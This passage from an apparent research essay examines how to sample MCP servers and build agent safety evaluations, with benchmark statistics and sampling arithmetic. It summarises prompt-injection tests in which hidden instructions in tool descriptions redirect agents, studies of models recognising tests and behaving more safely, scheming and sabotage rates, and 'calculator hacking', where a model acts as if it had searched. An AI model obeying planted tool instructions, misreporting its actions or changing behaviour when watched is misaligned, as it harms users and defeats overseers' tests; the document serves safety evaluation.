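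Most skills are plain text. In an earlier sample, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues found that skills rely mainly on written instructions and other static material, with few scripts. A plain-text skill gives the agent no new permissions. But if the agent has a shell and the developer's cloud login, a page explaining how to release a new version of the company's website makes the agent much more likely to do so, and to do it correctly. Adding that page would not change an inventory of the agent's tools.

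## Benchmarks built from public servers

Rebuilding a user's whole configuration takes a lot of work, so most evaluators instead pick some public servers, write tasks that need them, and give every model the same tools. Such a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) can use real servers but still not resemble a random sample of them, because its makers need servers they can start, reset and score.

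### How five benchmarks chose their servers

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen et al., 2025) uses servers picked by hand to cover six kinds of work, from map searches to 3D design. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2025) calls its 28 servers "representative" but gives no rule for choosing them. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru et al., 2026) lists four selection criteria, while *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen et al., 2025) uses servers filtered from a marketplace. The largest collection, *MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu et al., 2025), is mainly training data, with part held back for tests.

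| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | Hand-picked for variety and practical relevance |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 104 | None given |
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | Hand-picked: stable and well documented, varied in function, several related tools each, useful in tasks with many steps |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 | From 5,588 configurations on MCP.so: no key needed, acceptable quality on manual inspection |
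| MCP-Flow | 1,166 | 11,536 | 68,733 pairs of a request and a tool call | From six marketplaces: servers that a program could start without a key or proprietary software |

Hasan and colleagues gave figures of 18 servers and 202 tools for MCP-Universe, but the benchmark's own paper names 11 servers. The larger figures may come from a later version.

Bandi and colleagues also wanted a representative sample of the MCP ecosystem, but their criteria make the sample less representative. They required servers to have several related tools, which excludes single-purpose servers, and to be stable and well documented, which excludes many of the servers that an ordinary user might struggle with. MCP-Bench does include servers with only one tool, such as a movie recommender, but three large scientific and medical servers supply 83 of its 250 tools.

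MCP-Flow includes 1,166 servers, but only 356 (31%) returned valid responses when its team called their tools. For the other 810, the dataset has the tool definitions, plus requests and calls that a language model wrote. An evaluator can use these to check whether a model picks the right tool, but not what happens after the call.

### Why benchmark makers avoid passwords and stored data

According to Mo and colleagues, most MCP servers need an API key or an account with another service. An evaluator who included them would have to register for dozens of services and pay for some, as would anyone who reran the benchmark. A careless agent could also do damage in a real account.

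Benchmarks need stable servers so that their tasks still have correct answers a year later. Mo and colleagues note that 55.6% of the web services in ToolBench, an older benchmark, no longer work. Stateful servers, which keep data from one request to the next, are even harder to use because researchers have to set up the data before each task, track the changes and undo them afterwards. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) left out all stateful servers for this reason when narrowing 369 candidates to 33.

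Well-known servers save effort because they are more likely to work. In Afsar's samples, 67% of the curated servers started, compared with 49% of the randomly drawn ones. Well-known servers may also be easier for models to use. Wang, Niu and colleagues found that models did worse with servers from Glama and MCPHub than with those from Smithery. They suggest the models' internet training data contained less about these lesser-known servers, which is plausible but a guess.

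These rules are reasonable in a test of skill, but in a safety test they remove the servers that could do the most harm, because mailboxes, payment accounts and customer databases all need credentials and store lasting changes. If Astrix is right that 88% of open-source servers require credentials, a rule against keys excludes most of them before any check of quality. Requiring servers to run excludes more. Liu and colleagues, for example, dropped the servers they couldn't deploy from their study of version histories.

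Some of the smaller benchmarks include servers that require accounts. MCP-Universe includes GitHub and Notion, and MCP-Atlas includes Slack, Google Workspace, Airtable and MongoDB. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Flow, the two with the most servers, exclude any server that needs a key. A team can set up a few dozen accounts but not a thousand, so it has to choose between covering many servers and including the most consequential ones.

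Even with those accounts, MCP-Atlas can't detect most of the harm an agent might do with them. A judging model compares the agent's final answer with a list of facts, and nothing else affects the score. An agent that found the right figure and also deleted a row from the database would pass. This scoring is fair to agents that reach the answer by an unexpected route, but Bandi and colleagues warn against treating a good score as proof that an agent is safe.

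### How much the choice of servers changes a score

Most task areas in MCP-Universe depend on one main server, so comparing results by area gives some idea of how much the server matters. GPT-5, the best model that Luo and colleagues tested in 2025, completed 67.5% of the financial tasks, which use a Yahoo Finance server, but only 30.3% of the tasks that use GitHub's server. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap. The team replaced any task that models could easily do without the servers or could solve consistently within five attempts. The scores are therefore low by design and can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed at ordinary work.

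GPT-5's overall success rate was 43.7%. With 231 independent tasks, the margin of error would be about ±6 percentage points. But that margin applies to new tasks on the same servers. To predict how the model would do with other kinds of server, it is better to treat the six areas as the sample. Their success rates average 44.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. If they were a random draw, the 95% margin would be

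$$2.57 \times \frac{14.1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

where 2.57 is the multiplier for a sample of six. Luo and colleagues chose the areas deliberately, so even this is only a rough guide. The margins of about 2.5 points in MCP-Atlas are too narrow for the same purpose, because Bandi and colleagues calculate them by resampling tasks that all use the same 36 servers.

MCP-Flow provides a cleaner comparison. It randomly set aside some servers to test models trained on its data on unfamiliar ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had no such training, so both groups of servers should have been equally unfamiliar to it. Yet it picked the right tool for 85.8% of requests in the main test group and only 72.6% of those for the servers set aside. GPT-4o fell from 88.6% to 81.4%. The most likely explanation is that the second group happened to contain harder servers. If so, even a random choice among more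 than a thousand servers can change a score by 7 to 13 points.

### Safety tests on real servers

Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, compare six MCP safety suites and find that only two, their own and MCPTox, use real servers.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models obey hidden instructions in tool descriptions. It uses 353 tools from 45 servers found in the protocol's own collection and a community catalogue, and has 1,348 test cases written with the help of language models. (The paper's counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497 rather than 1,348.) Each case puts one server's real tool definitions, one malicious definition and a harmless request in the model's prompt. The model replies with proposed tool calls, and the attack succeeds if the model proposes using a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose.

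MCPTox scores a tool call before any server runs it. The filesystem server, for example, would refuse to open a file outside its permitted folder, but MCPTox would still record the attempt as a successful attack. That is the right rule for measuring how easily an attacker can mislead a model, but it overstates how often the attacker would get anything.

On average, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases across 20 model settings. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

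The team also counted an attack as a failure if the model called the malicious tool itself, because such a call is easier to notice. About 19% of failed attacks ended this way. If that share holds for every model, counting them as successes would raise the average success rate by about 12 percentage points. But some of those calls were reasonable, such as calling a tool that claims to tell the time when the user asked for the time.

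Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable to attack. Turning on reasoning mode in four Qwen3 models raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 points. The evidence on size is mixed, because the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the next largest. A low attack success rate can also mean a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

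Using real servers doesn't make the attacks realistic. MCPTox also tested attacks from an older benchmark by putting them into tool descriptions. Qwen3-8B followed 0.1% of these, compared with 41.8% of the attacks written for MCPTox. The older attacks were designed for tool output, which a model reads at a different point than tool descriptions. A success rate therefore depends at least as much on who wrote the attacks as on where the tools came from.

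MCP-SafetyBench, by Zong and colleagues, runs its servers. Its 245 cases are tasks from five of the six areas in MCP-Universe, each with one attack added. Programs check separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. In one case, the user asks who owns shares in a company, and an altered tool makes the agent look up a different company, so the agent fails the task and the attack succeeds.

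Task completion and attack resistance both need to be scored because an agent that does nothing would resist most attacks. Zong and colleagues found no model that was strong on both, and models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks. Attacks inside the host, such as altering the user's request on its way to the model, succeeded most often.

The attack comes from a server in about 75% of the cases, from the user's input in 13% and from the host in 12%. Zong and colleagues say this mix reflects realistic threats because agents have to trust many third-party tools. They don't base it on a count of real attacks, and Kraishan's search of the official registry found no crude examples of hidden instructions in tool descriptions. The overall success rate depends on the mix, so the rates for each kind of attack are more useful.

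MCP-SafetyBench also uses the servers that Luo and colleagues picked, and Hasan and colleagues used MCP-Universe for their experiment on descriptions. The results on skill, wording and safety therefore depend heavily on the same few servers, and a quirk in one server can affect all three. For example, the Yahoo Finance server has an unusual rule about end dates. Luo and colleagues attribute mistakes over this rule to models misusing an unfamiliar tool, while Hasan and colleagues treat the rule as something missing from the tool's description.

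MCPHunt and APEX-Harm, the two 2026 tests described earlier, give the agent eight MCP servers at once, so they can detect harms that require two servers. MCPTox can't detect these harms because each of its cases has only one real server.

### Repeated tools in benchmarks

Other benchmarks use tool definitions that don't come from MCP servers. Afsar compared the names and descriptions of tools from the random draw with those in two of these benchmarks, version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v4) and the English part of UltraTool. Tools count as near-duplicates if their similarity score is at least 0.70, using the same method as before.

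| Collection | Records | Exact repeats | Near-duplicates after removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tools from 195 servers | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% |

The exact repeats look alarming but have a simple cause. Each task in these benchmarks comes with its own list of tools. If 50 tasks offer the same weather tool, the files contain 50 copies of it, and 49 count as repeats. When the average tool appears *r* times, the share of repeats is 1 − 1/*r*. BFCL has 8,726 records of 2,724 different tools, so *r* is about 3.2 and

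$$1 - \frac{1}{3.2} \approx 69\%$$

For UltraTool, *r* is about 6.9. Asking several questions about one tool is a sensible way to test a model. The repeats cause problems only if someone reports the number of records as the number of tools, or puts copies of the same tool in both the training and test sets.

The near-duplicates in BFCL are a more serious concern. Almost all of them (16.4 of the 16.7 points) match a tool in a different task, so some tasks that look independent test nearly the same thing. Among the real tools, every near-duplicate was on the same server as its match.

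That contrast is probably too favourable to real tools. Afsar had all the tools in the BFCL files that list them, but only a small sample of the registry's tools, which misses most matches between servers. The contrast also depends on grouping, because a BFCL task has 1.8 different tools on average and a server has 14.2, so a match in BFCL is less likely to fall within the same group.

UltraTool has fewer near-duplicates than real servers do, so Afsar makes no claim about how repetitive invented tools are in general. Bandi and colleagues describe BFCL as a mixture of synthetic and real tools, so some of its repetition may come from the real tools. The method also compares only words, so it would count two UltraTool tools that do the same job under different descriptions as unrelated.

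### Longer tool lists

The number of tools an agent is given can also affect its results. Servers in Afsar's sample have a median of 8 tools and an average of 14, so a person with five servers could easily give the model 40 to 70 tools, plus those built into the host. MCP-Atlas provides 6 to 37 tools per task. MCP-Bench adds ten unrelated servers to every task, which adds more than 100 tools.

Wang, Niu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that long lists make it harder to choose the right tool. Averaged over their three test groups, GPT-4o picked the right tool for 85% of requests when given 10 tools and 72% when given 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 80% to 68%. Luo and colleagues saw the same tendency when they connected seven servers with 94 tools for every task, but their counts were small. In the largest drop they describe, Claude Sonnet 4 went from completing 10 of 45 navigation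 tasks to completing 5.

Tang and colleagues tested newer models and a possible remedy. They took 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, each with about 15 tools on average, and presented the tools in two ways. One was the usual flat list. The other was a tree that grouped the tools by function, in which the model first chose promising branches and then picked tools from them. A task counted as complete if the answer covered at least 75% of the expected facts. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they repeated the experiment after adding random tools to each task:

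| Tools shown | Completed with flat list | Completed with groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 61 | 70 | +9 |
| 30 more | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 50 more | 54 | 66 | +12 |

On the original lists, three other models gained 1, 2 and 8 points from grouping. Tang and colleagues conclude that grouping helps more as the list gets longer, but gains of 9, 0 and 12 don't form a clear trend. The flat-list score even rose when they added 30 tools. A gap of 12 could be due to chance if the two columns came from separate sets of 100 tasks. Both used the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper gives only totals.

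The grouped version also made the model choose in stages, which might help by itself. Repeating the test with tools sorted into arbitrary groups would show how much grouping by function matters. Still, like the MCP-Flow results, these suggest that the same model can score differently on the same tasks depending on how many tools it is given and how they are arranged.

These experiments measured skill, so the effect of a longer tool list on safety is unknown. A longer list could make an agent more likely to pick a destructive tool by mistake, or a harmless tool might distract it from an attacker's instructions. An evaluator can test this by running the same safety cases with a short list and a long one.

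### Can a few dozen servers stand in for the rest?

Tang and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a few dozen curated servers cover only a small part of the functions that deployed agents face. This is clearly true of published tools. Even if all 220 tools in MCP-Atlas had different functions, they would cover less than 0.4% of the 58,915 functions in Tang and colleagues' collection. The 11,536 tools in MCP-Flow could cover at most 20%.

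But the collection describes what developers have published, and deployed agents may use very little of it. In Stein's data, 13 servers accounted for 79% of npm downloads. A benchmark with a few dozen well-chosen servers could therefore cover most downloads while including hardly any of the published functions. It is unclear how close existing benchmarks come to covering most downloads. MCP-Atlas includes the GitHub and filesystem servers but not Playwright. Neither the benchmarks nor the marketplaces include the servers that companies build for internal use.

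Small suites also have advantages over large samples. Experts can solve each task by hand and check the answer, as they did for MCP-Atlas. The team can keep server versions constant and restart the servers between tasks, so that two models face nearly the same conditions. If an agent leaks a password through a real mail server in one of these tests, the developer has a flaw to fix, even if that server is unusual.

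A small suite can't show how common the flaw is, or whether a model that did well on 36 servers would do well on others. Tang and colleagues could partly address this without running new tests, because they have already matched MCP-Atlas's 220 tools to functions in their collection. Adding up the downloads of all servers with those functions would give a rough estimate of how much server use the benchmark covers.

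## When a registry sample is a valid test of agent safety

Suppose an evaluator draws servers from a registry, connects an agent to them, gives it tasks and finds that it does something harmful in 5% of runs. To conclude that agents in use fail about as often, the evaluator has to accept four premises:

1. The listed servers resemble the servers that agents use.
2. The evaluator can run the sampled servers or simulate them faithfully.
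3. The evaluator can assemble servers drawn one at a time into realistic configurations.
4. The test tasks resemble real requests.
5. Therefore, the failure rate in the test is close to the rate in deployment.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may be false if the model can tell when it is being tested.

Evaluators rarely check step 5. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found none that researchers had compared with real incidents. The best check so far concerns ChatGPT, not MCP servers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) took recent conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour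 in the new replies with the rates in real traffic after release. Across 60 pairs of a model and a misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation worked only about as well overall as assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation helped mainly where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and it had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where that happened.

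Because the requests and tools came from the deployment itself, premises 1, 3 and 4 were nearly true. The largest errors came from premise 2. One involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated and the real environment. An evaluator who starts from a registry has the same problem and must also justify premises 1, 3 and 4.

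### Premise 1: listed servers and servers in use

The best support for the first premise is that established companies also publish servers. According to Stein, the companies behind official servers produce about 20% of the AI-specific revenue in the UK's AI sector, but a company's revenue is weak evidence about who runs its server.

The usage data are evidence against the premise. A plain random draw contains too few action tools, so the test agent has less power than many real agents. Weighting by usage can correct much of this, but it can't add the internal servers that companies never publish. A company that wants to know about its own agents doesn't need the premise, because it can sample from its internal list of servers.

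### Premise 2: live servers and simulated ones

Many public servers run. In Afsar's random draw, 49% started as published, and Chen and colleagues got 58% of theirs working with repairs. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) got only 35 of 91 MCP repositories to run, partly because the set included libraries and examples as well as servers.

The chance that every server starts falls quickly as servers are combined. For three servers that start independently, it is 0.49³, or about 12%, without repair and 0.58³, or about 20%, with repair. Servers that people have put in a configuration file probably work more often than these rates suggest, but an evaluator should expect to drop many configurations or simulate part of them.

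The main options compare as follows:

| Method | Danger to outsiders | Cost | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live server, real account | High, because messages and payments go out | Usage fees and repairing any damage | Highest |
| Live server, test account | Lower, if the account can't reach strangers | An account per service and a reset after each run | High, though a new account may look empty |
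| Simulator coded from recorded calls | None after the recording | Live access once, then cheap | Good where someone has measured it |
| Model that invents replies from documentation | None | Model calls only | Poor for single calls |

Cost pushes evaluators toward simulated tools. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a simulator that invents replies from documentation. Its developers added it because Smithery charges for heavy use. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that the most accessible services are often read-only, and that models acting as simulators tend to invent facts and lose track of earlier changes. Losing track of changes is the worse fault in a safety test, because the harm is usually a change the agent made.

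Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured how much recorded calls help. They used 12 servers tied to personal accounts, including Slack, Instagram and the office suite Lark. They ran the real servers with test accounts and recorded valid calls. A model then made some of those calls invalid, for example by leaving out a required field, and the team recorded the resulting errors. A model used these records to write a Python program for each tool. Each program stores changes, such as a new calendar event.

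The team compared the simulators with the real Lark server on 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. The simulator matched the real server's decision to accept or reject the call in 47 cases (94%). A simulator built from documentation alone matched in 29 (58%), little better than chance. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which could make a dangerous agent look harmless, and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones, which could make a harmless agent look dangerous.

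With only 50 calls from one product, the true figure for the better simulator could be from about 84% to 98%. If each call independently has a 94% chance of a correct response, only 54% of ten-call tasks would run without an error. But many errors don't affect the outcome. In *Gecko* (2026), a model that judged whether agents had completed their tasks recognised 96.7% of successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used simulated ones. It recognised failures equally often with both.

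The most realistic simulator so far needed private data. Williams and colleagues worked with about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff. Their simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only network services. A second model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The team tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might do better. An outsider who starts from a registry can get an open-source server's code but none of the sessions.

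Simulated tools can also be too reliable. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, presumably because the agent looks for a workaround. An evaluator who excludes every server that times out, or simulates it without faults, removes those failures from the test.

The evidence conflicts on whether poor fidelity makes agents look safer or more dangerous. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that it makes them look safer, citing unsafe rates of 50–86% in a benchmark with real software in containers and 23.9% in one where a model simulated the tools. Those benchmarks used different tasks and models, so the gap may have nothing to do with fidelity. An audit of Google's Gemini agents, summarised in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), suggests the opposite. Measured sabotage fell to near zero when the auditors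 made the environment more realistic and nudged the agent less. They changed both at once, so the audit doesn't isolate the effect of realism either. Evaluators therefore can't correct a simulated result by moving it up or down by a standard amount.

Simulating most cases and checking a few live is a sensible compromise. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes adding tool failures to the simulator, then moving selected cases to test versions of real applications, and finally running a few in monitored real work, with a person approving any serious action. If the same cases give similar rates at each step, the evaluator has reason to trust the results for cases that were only simulated.

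### Premise 3: from single servers to configurations

A single tool can greatly change a test's result. Li, Fung and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hopman and colleagues in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming (covertly working against the user or developer) from 59% to 3%. An evaluator who combines randomly drawn servers may therefore measure the failure rate of agents that nobody has built. The evaluator also can't work out how often two tools appear together from how often each one appears.

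The fix is to sample whole configurations from the project files behind the dataset from Tounoussi and colleagues, instead of sampling single servers. The registry is then used only to look up what each server is. This replaces premise 3 with the weaker premise that public configuration files resemble private ones. A file still doesn't show which of its servers the agent uses.

### Premise 4: test tasks and real requests

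Safety evaluators choose difficult situations on purpose, which makes the fourth premise false for most safety tests. The overall failure rate depends on how common each situation is:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_s (\text{share of sessions in situation } s) \times (\text{failure rate in } s)$$

In MCPTox, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 36.5% of the time. If one session in 10,000 contained such an attack, these attacks would cause harm in about 4 sessions per 100,000. MCPTox measures the success rate, but surveys of registries don't measure how often sessions contain an attack.

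Which model looks safest also depends on the task. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no agreement between the rankings. GPT-5.4 fully carried out only 4% of harmful requests in one benchmark, among the best results, but followed the planted instructions in every case of another. The benchmarks test different weaknesses, so the disagreement isn't a defect in itself, but a model's average score would depend on the mix of benchmarks.

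The obvious remedy is to use real requests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes LURE, a method that replays a real agent session and adds the test request at the end. Outsiders can use public logs, with some loss of accuracy. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their average forecast error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reports that the public data did worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, which is what a tool test measures. Public logs of coding agents should be a better source for coding tasks. Comparable logs of agents that handle mail or money would be much harder to publish because the sessions contain private data.

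### Does the model know it is a test?

When asked, models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

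Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast. GPT-5.2 classified 99–100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Part of this contrast may come from comparing everyday chat with exam questions and coding problems, which look different whether or not the reader is thinking about tests. Models mention being tested less often when they aren't asked about it. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning in 26.8% of runs designed to provoke scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations.

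A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had noticed while it was working.

Researchers disagree about whether recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews three studies from the same year:

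- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated suspicion had little causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models.
- Aranguri and Bloom found that suspicion went with safer behaviour in several models, and that it caused more refusals in one, Kimi K2.5.
- Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

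The effect probably differs between models. In *SayDo* (2026), where models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer to an evaluation but still carried out the dangerous order.

Even if the whole difference were causal, the size of the error would depend on how often the model is suspicious. Suppose it suspects every test but only 5% of real tasks. The test would show a failure rate of 24%, while the real rate would be

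$$0.05 \times 24\% + 0.95 \times 39\% \approx 38\%$$

*SayDo* found that, across its models, 6% of runs raised suspicion of a test when the models received feedback from the simulated robot. If the agent suspected its test runs at only that rate, the test would also show about 38%, with almost no error. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the agent suspects a test, both during testing and in real use.

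Realistic context can make tests hard to distinguish from real use. In the simulated deployments of Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of conversations as tests, almost the same as for real traffic. Realistic tools alone are probably not enough. The model classified every SWE-bench transcript as a test, even though the tasks come from real software projects. Its reasoning mentioned features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Connecting an agent to real servers removes strange tools as a possible giveaway, but the wording of the task, an empty mailbox or an implausibly convenient password file can still reveal the test.

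None of these experiments replaces invented tools with registry tools while keeping everything else the same. An evaluator could do this with little effort by running the same tasks with both kinds of tools and comparing the detection scores. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing detection scores with every safety result, and their software works with any test written for Inspect, a common evaluation framework.

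### Four purposes and what each requires

An average failure rate is only one of the things an evaluator might want from a registry, and it is the most demanding.

| Purpose | Listed servers resemble used ones | Servers run faithfully | Realistic configurations | Realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate average risk | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Cover many kinds of tool | Not needed | One working server of each kind | Not needed | Not needed |
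| Find rare, severe failures | Not needed | Needed for the dangerous tools | The combination has to be possible | The request has to be possible |
| Give early warning of new capabilities | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

To cover many kinds of tool, an evaluator should sample functions rather than servers, because a random sample of servers includes many versions of popular ideas and misses unusual ones. With a classification like that of Tang and colleagues, the evaluator can pick a few hundred functions and find one working server for each. The result is a list of which functions the agent handled safely and which it didn't. An average over that list would be meaningless, because each function counts once regardless of how many people use it.

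Popularity is a poor guide to rare and severe failures. A little-used server that sends cryptocurrency can cause a larger loss than the most downloaded documentation tool. Random sampling also needs many runs to find rare failures. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one. OpenAI, with far more data, doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Testing the dangerous tools directly, in the worst plausible situation, makes more sense. Such a test can prove that a failure is possible, but a clean result is weak evidence that the failure is rare.

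Using a registry for early warning doesn't require running any agent, but it does assume that developers publish a kind of tool before it comes into wide use. Stein gives the example of an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic built the same function into its chat application in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. Someone watching GitHub could have tested what an agent might do with other people's appointments before either company released the feature.

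This is a single case, chosen after the fact. Anthropic had released the protocol only ten days before the server appeared, and a calendar is among the first things to connect to an assistant, so the companies may already have been planning the feature. The case also doesn't show how many published functions never reached a large product. A fair test would take every function in a registry on a given date, follow them for a year, and compare the share that major products adopted with the share they adopted of functions nobody had published.

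The warning may also weaken as tools become easier to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. When an agent can write a server in minutes, publishing one is weaker evidence that people want it. Stein also suggests that agents may write tools for a single job and never publish them, so nobody monitoring a registry would see them.

### A design for 300 configurations

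An evaluator who wants an average rate can get a defensible one for a clearly defined population. Suppose the budget allows 300 configurations, and the sampling frame is a saved copy of public configuration files like those in the dataset from Tounoussi and colleagues.

The evaluator first removes duplicate configuration files, then looks up the tools of every server in each remaining file. This requires tool definitions but no test runs, so it is feasible for thousands of files. The evaluator then groups the configurations by their most powerful tool and by whether all their servers are widely downloaded. Payment tools rank highest, followed by shells, other action tools, and read-only tools.

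Within each group the evaluator draws at random, taking more payment and shell configurations than their share of the frame would justify. The shares and failures below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Group | Share of files | Drawn | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tools | 2% | 60 | 12 |
| Shell, all servers widely used | 18% | 50 | 5 |
| Shell, some server little used | 10% | 50 | 8 |
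| Other action tools, all servers widely used | 30% | 50 | 2 |
| Other action tools, some server little used | 15% | 40 | 2 |
| Read-only tools | 25% | 50 | 0 |

Each configuration runs in the host it was written for, with that host's built-in tools. Many of the configurations are for coding agents, so even an agent in the table's last row may have a shell. The evaluator runs an ordinary request from public logs twice, once unchanged and once with a planted attack. It keeps the two failure rates separate, and the table shows only one of them.

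In total, 29 of 300 runs failed, or 9.7%. That number is too high as an estimate for the frame, because the design deliberately favoured dangerous configurations. To correct it, the evaluator multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of files:

$$0.02 \times \tfrac{12}{60} + 0.18 \times \tfrac{5}{50} + 0.10 \times \tfrac{8}{50} + 0.30 \times \tfrac{2}{50} + 0.15 \times \tfrac{2}{40} + 0.25 \times 0 \approx 5.8\%$$

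The margin of error is about ±2.6 percentage points, the same as for a plain random sample of 300 with that failure rate. The extra payment runs barely reduce overall precision here, and they allow a separate estimate for payment configurations. A plain random sample would have included about six of these, too few to estimate their failure rate.

If the files contain fewer than 60 payment configurations, the evaluator can add a payment server to other real files to reach 60. Runs on these modified files are useful for finding failures, but the evaluator should leave them out of the weighted average because the modified configurations are not part of the sampling frame.

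Many draws will fail to run. A log of every exclusion, like Afsar's, is even more important for configurations than for single servers. The evaluator should record the reason for each exclusion, using separate categories for at least unidentified servers, packages that no longer exist, failures to start, missing credentials, and accounts too dangerous to use. The log should also mark which servers the evaluator repaired or simulated. When a draw fails, the evaluator takes the next one in the random order rather than a convenient substitute.

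### If none of the 300 fails

Suppose instead that no run fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent with equal weight, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

Afsar uses the same formula for servers with safety annotations on only some of their tools, and found none among 194 servers, which gives an upper bound of 1.53% on their share.

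A failure rate of 1% would still be high for an agent in daily use, because someone who gave it 20 tasks a day could expect a failure about every five days. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. If a misbehaviour were as frequent as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4, at 35.2 per 100,000, there would be about a 90% chance of not seeing it in 300 runs.

Uneven weights loosen the bound. In the design above, configurations with widely used action tools make up 30% of the files but only 50 of the runs. With 50 clean runs, their own failure rate could be as high as 5.8%. If every failure happened in that group, the rate for the whole frame would be

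$$0.30 \times 5.8\% \approx 1.7\%$$

This is the worst case for these groups, so the 1.7% bound holds however failures are distributed among them. The 1.0% bound would apply if all groups failed equally often, but there is no reason to assume they do. For the payment group alone, 60 runs without a failure give a bound of 4.9%. A plain random sample would have included six payment runs, giving a bound of 39%.

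The bound is even looser if the runs are not independent. If the 300 runs were three runs each of 100 configurations, and repeated runs always had the same outcome, the bound would be 3%. Popular servers have a similar effect. If the same GitHub server is in half of the configurations, a quirk that makes it safe in the test affects 150 runs.

The bound also covers only the configurations that ran. Suppose the evaluator had to draw 500 configurations to get 300 working ones, and the excluded 40% would have failed 10% of the time. The failure rate for the full frame would then be at least 4%, even though the evaluator saw no failures. The excluded group is likely to contain most of the real mailboxes and payment accounts, so its failures could be more serious. An evaluator can estimate the excluded group's failure rate by simulating a random part of it, and should report that result separately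 from the live runs.
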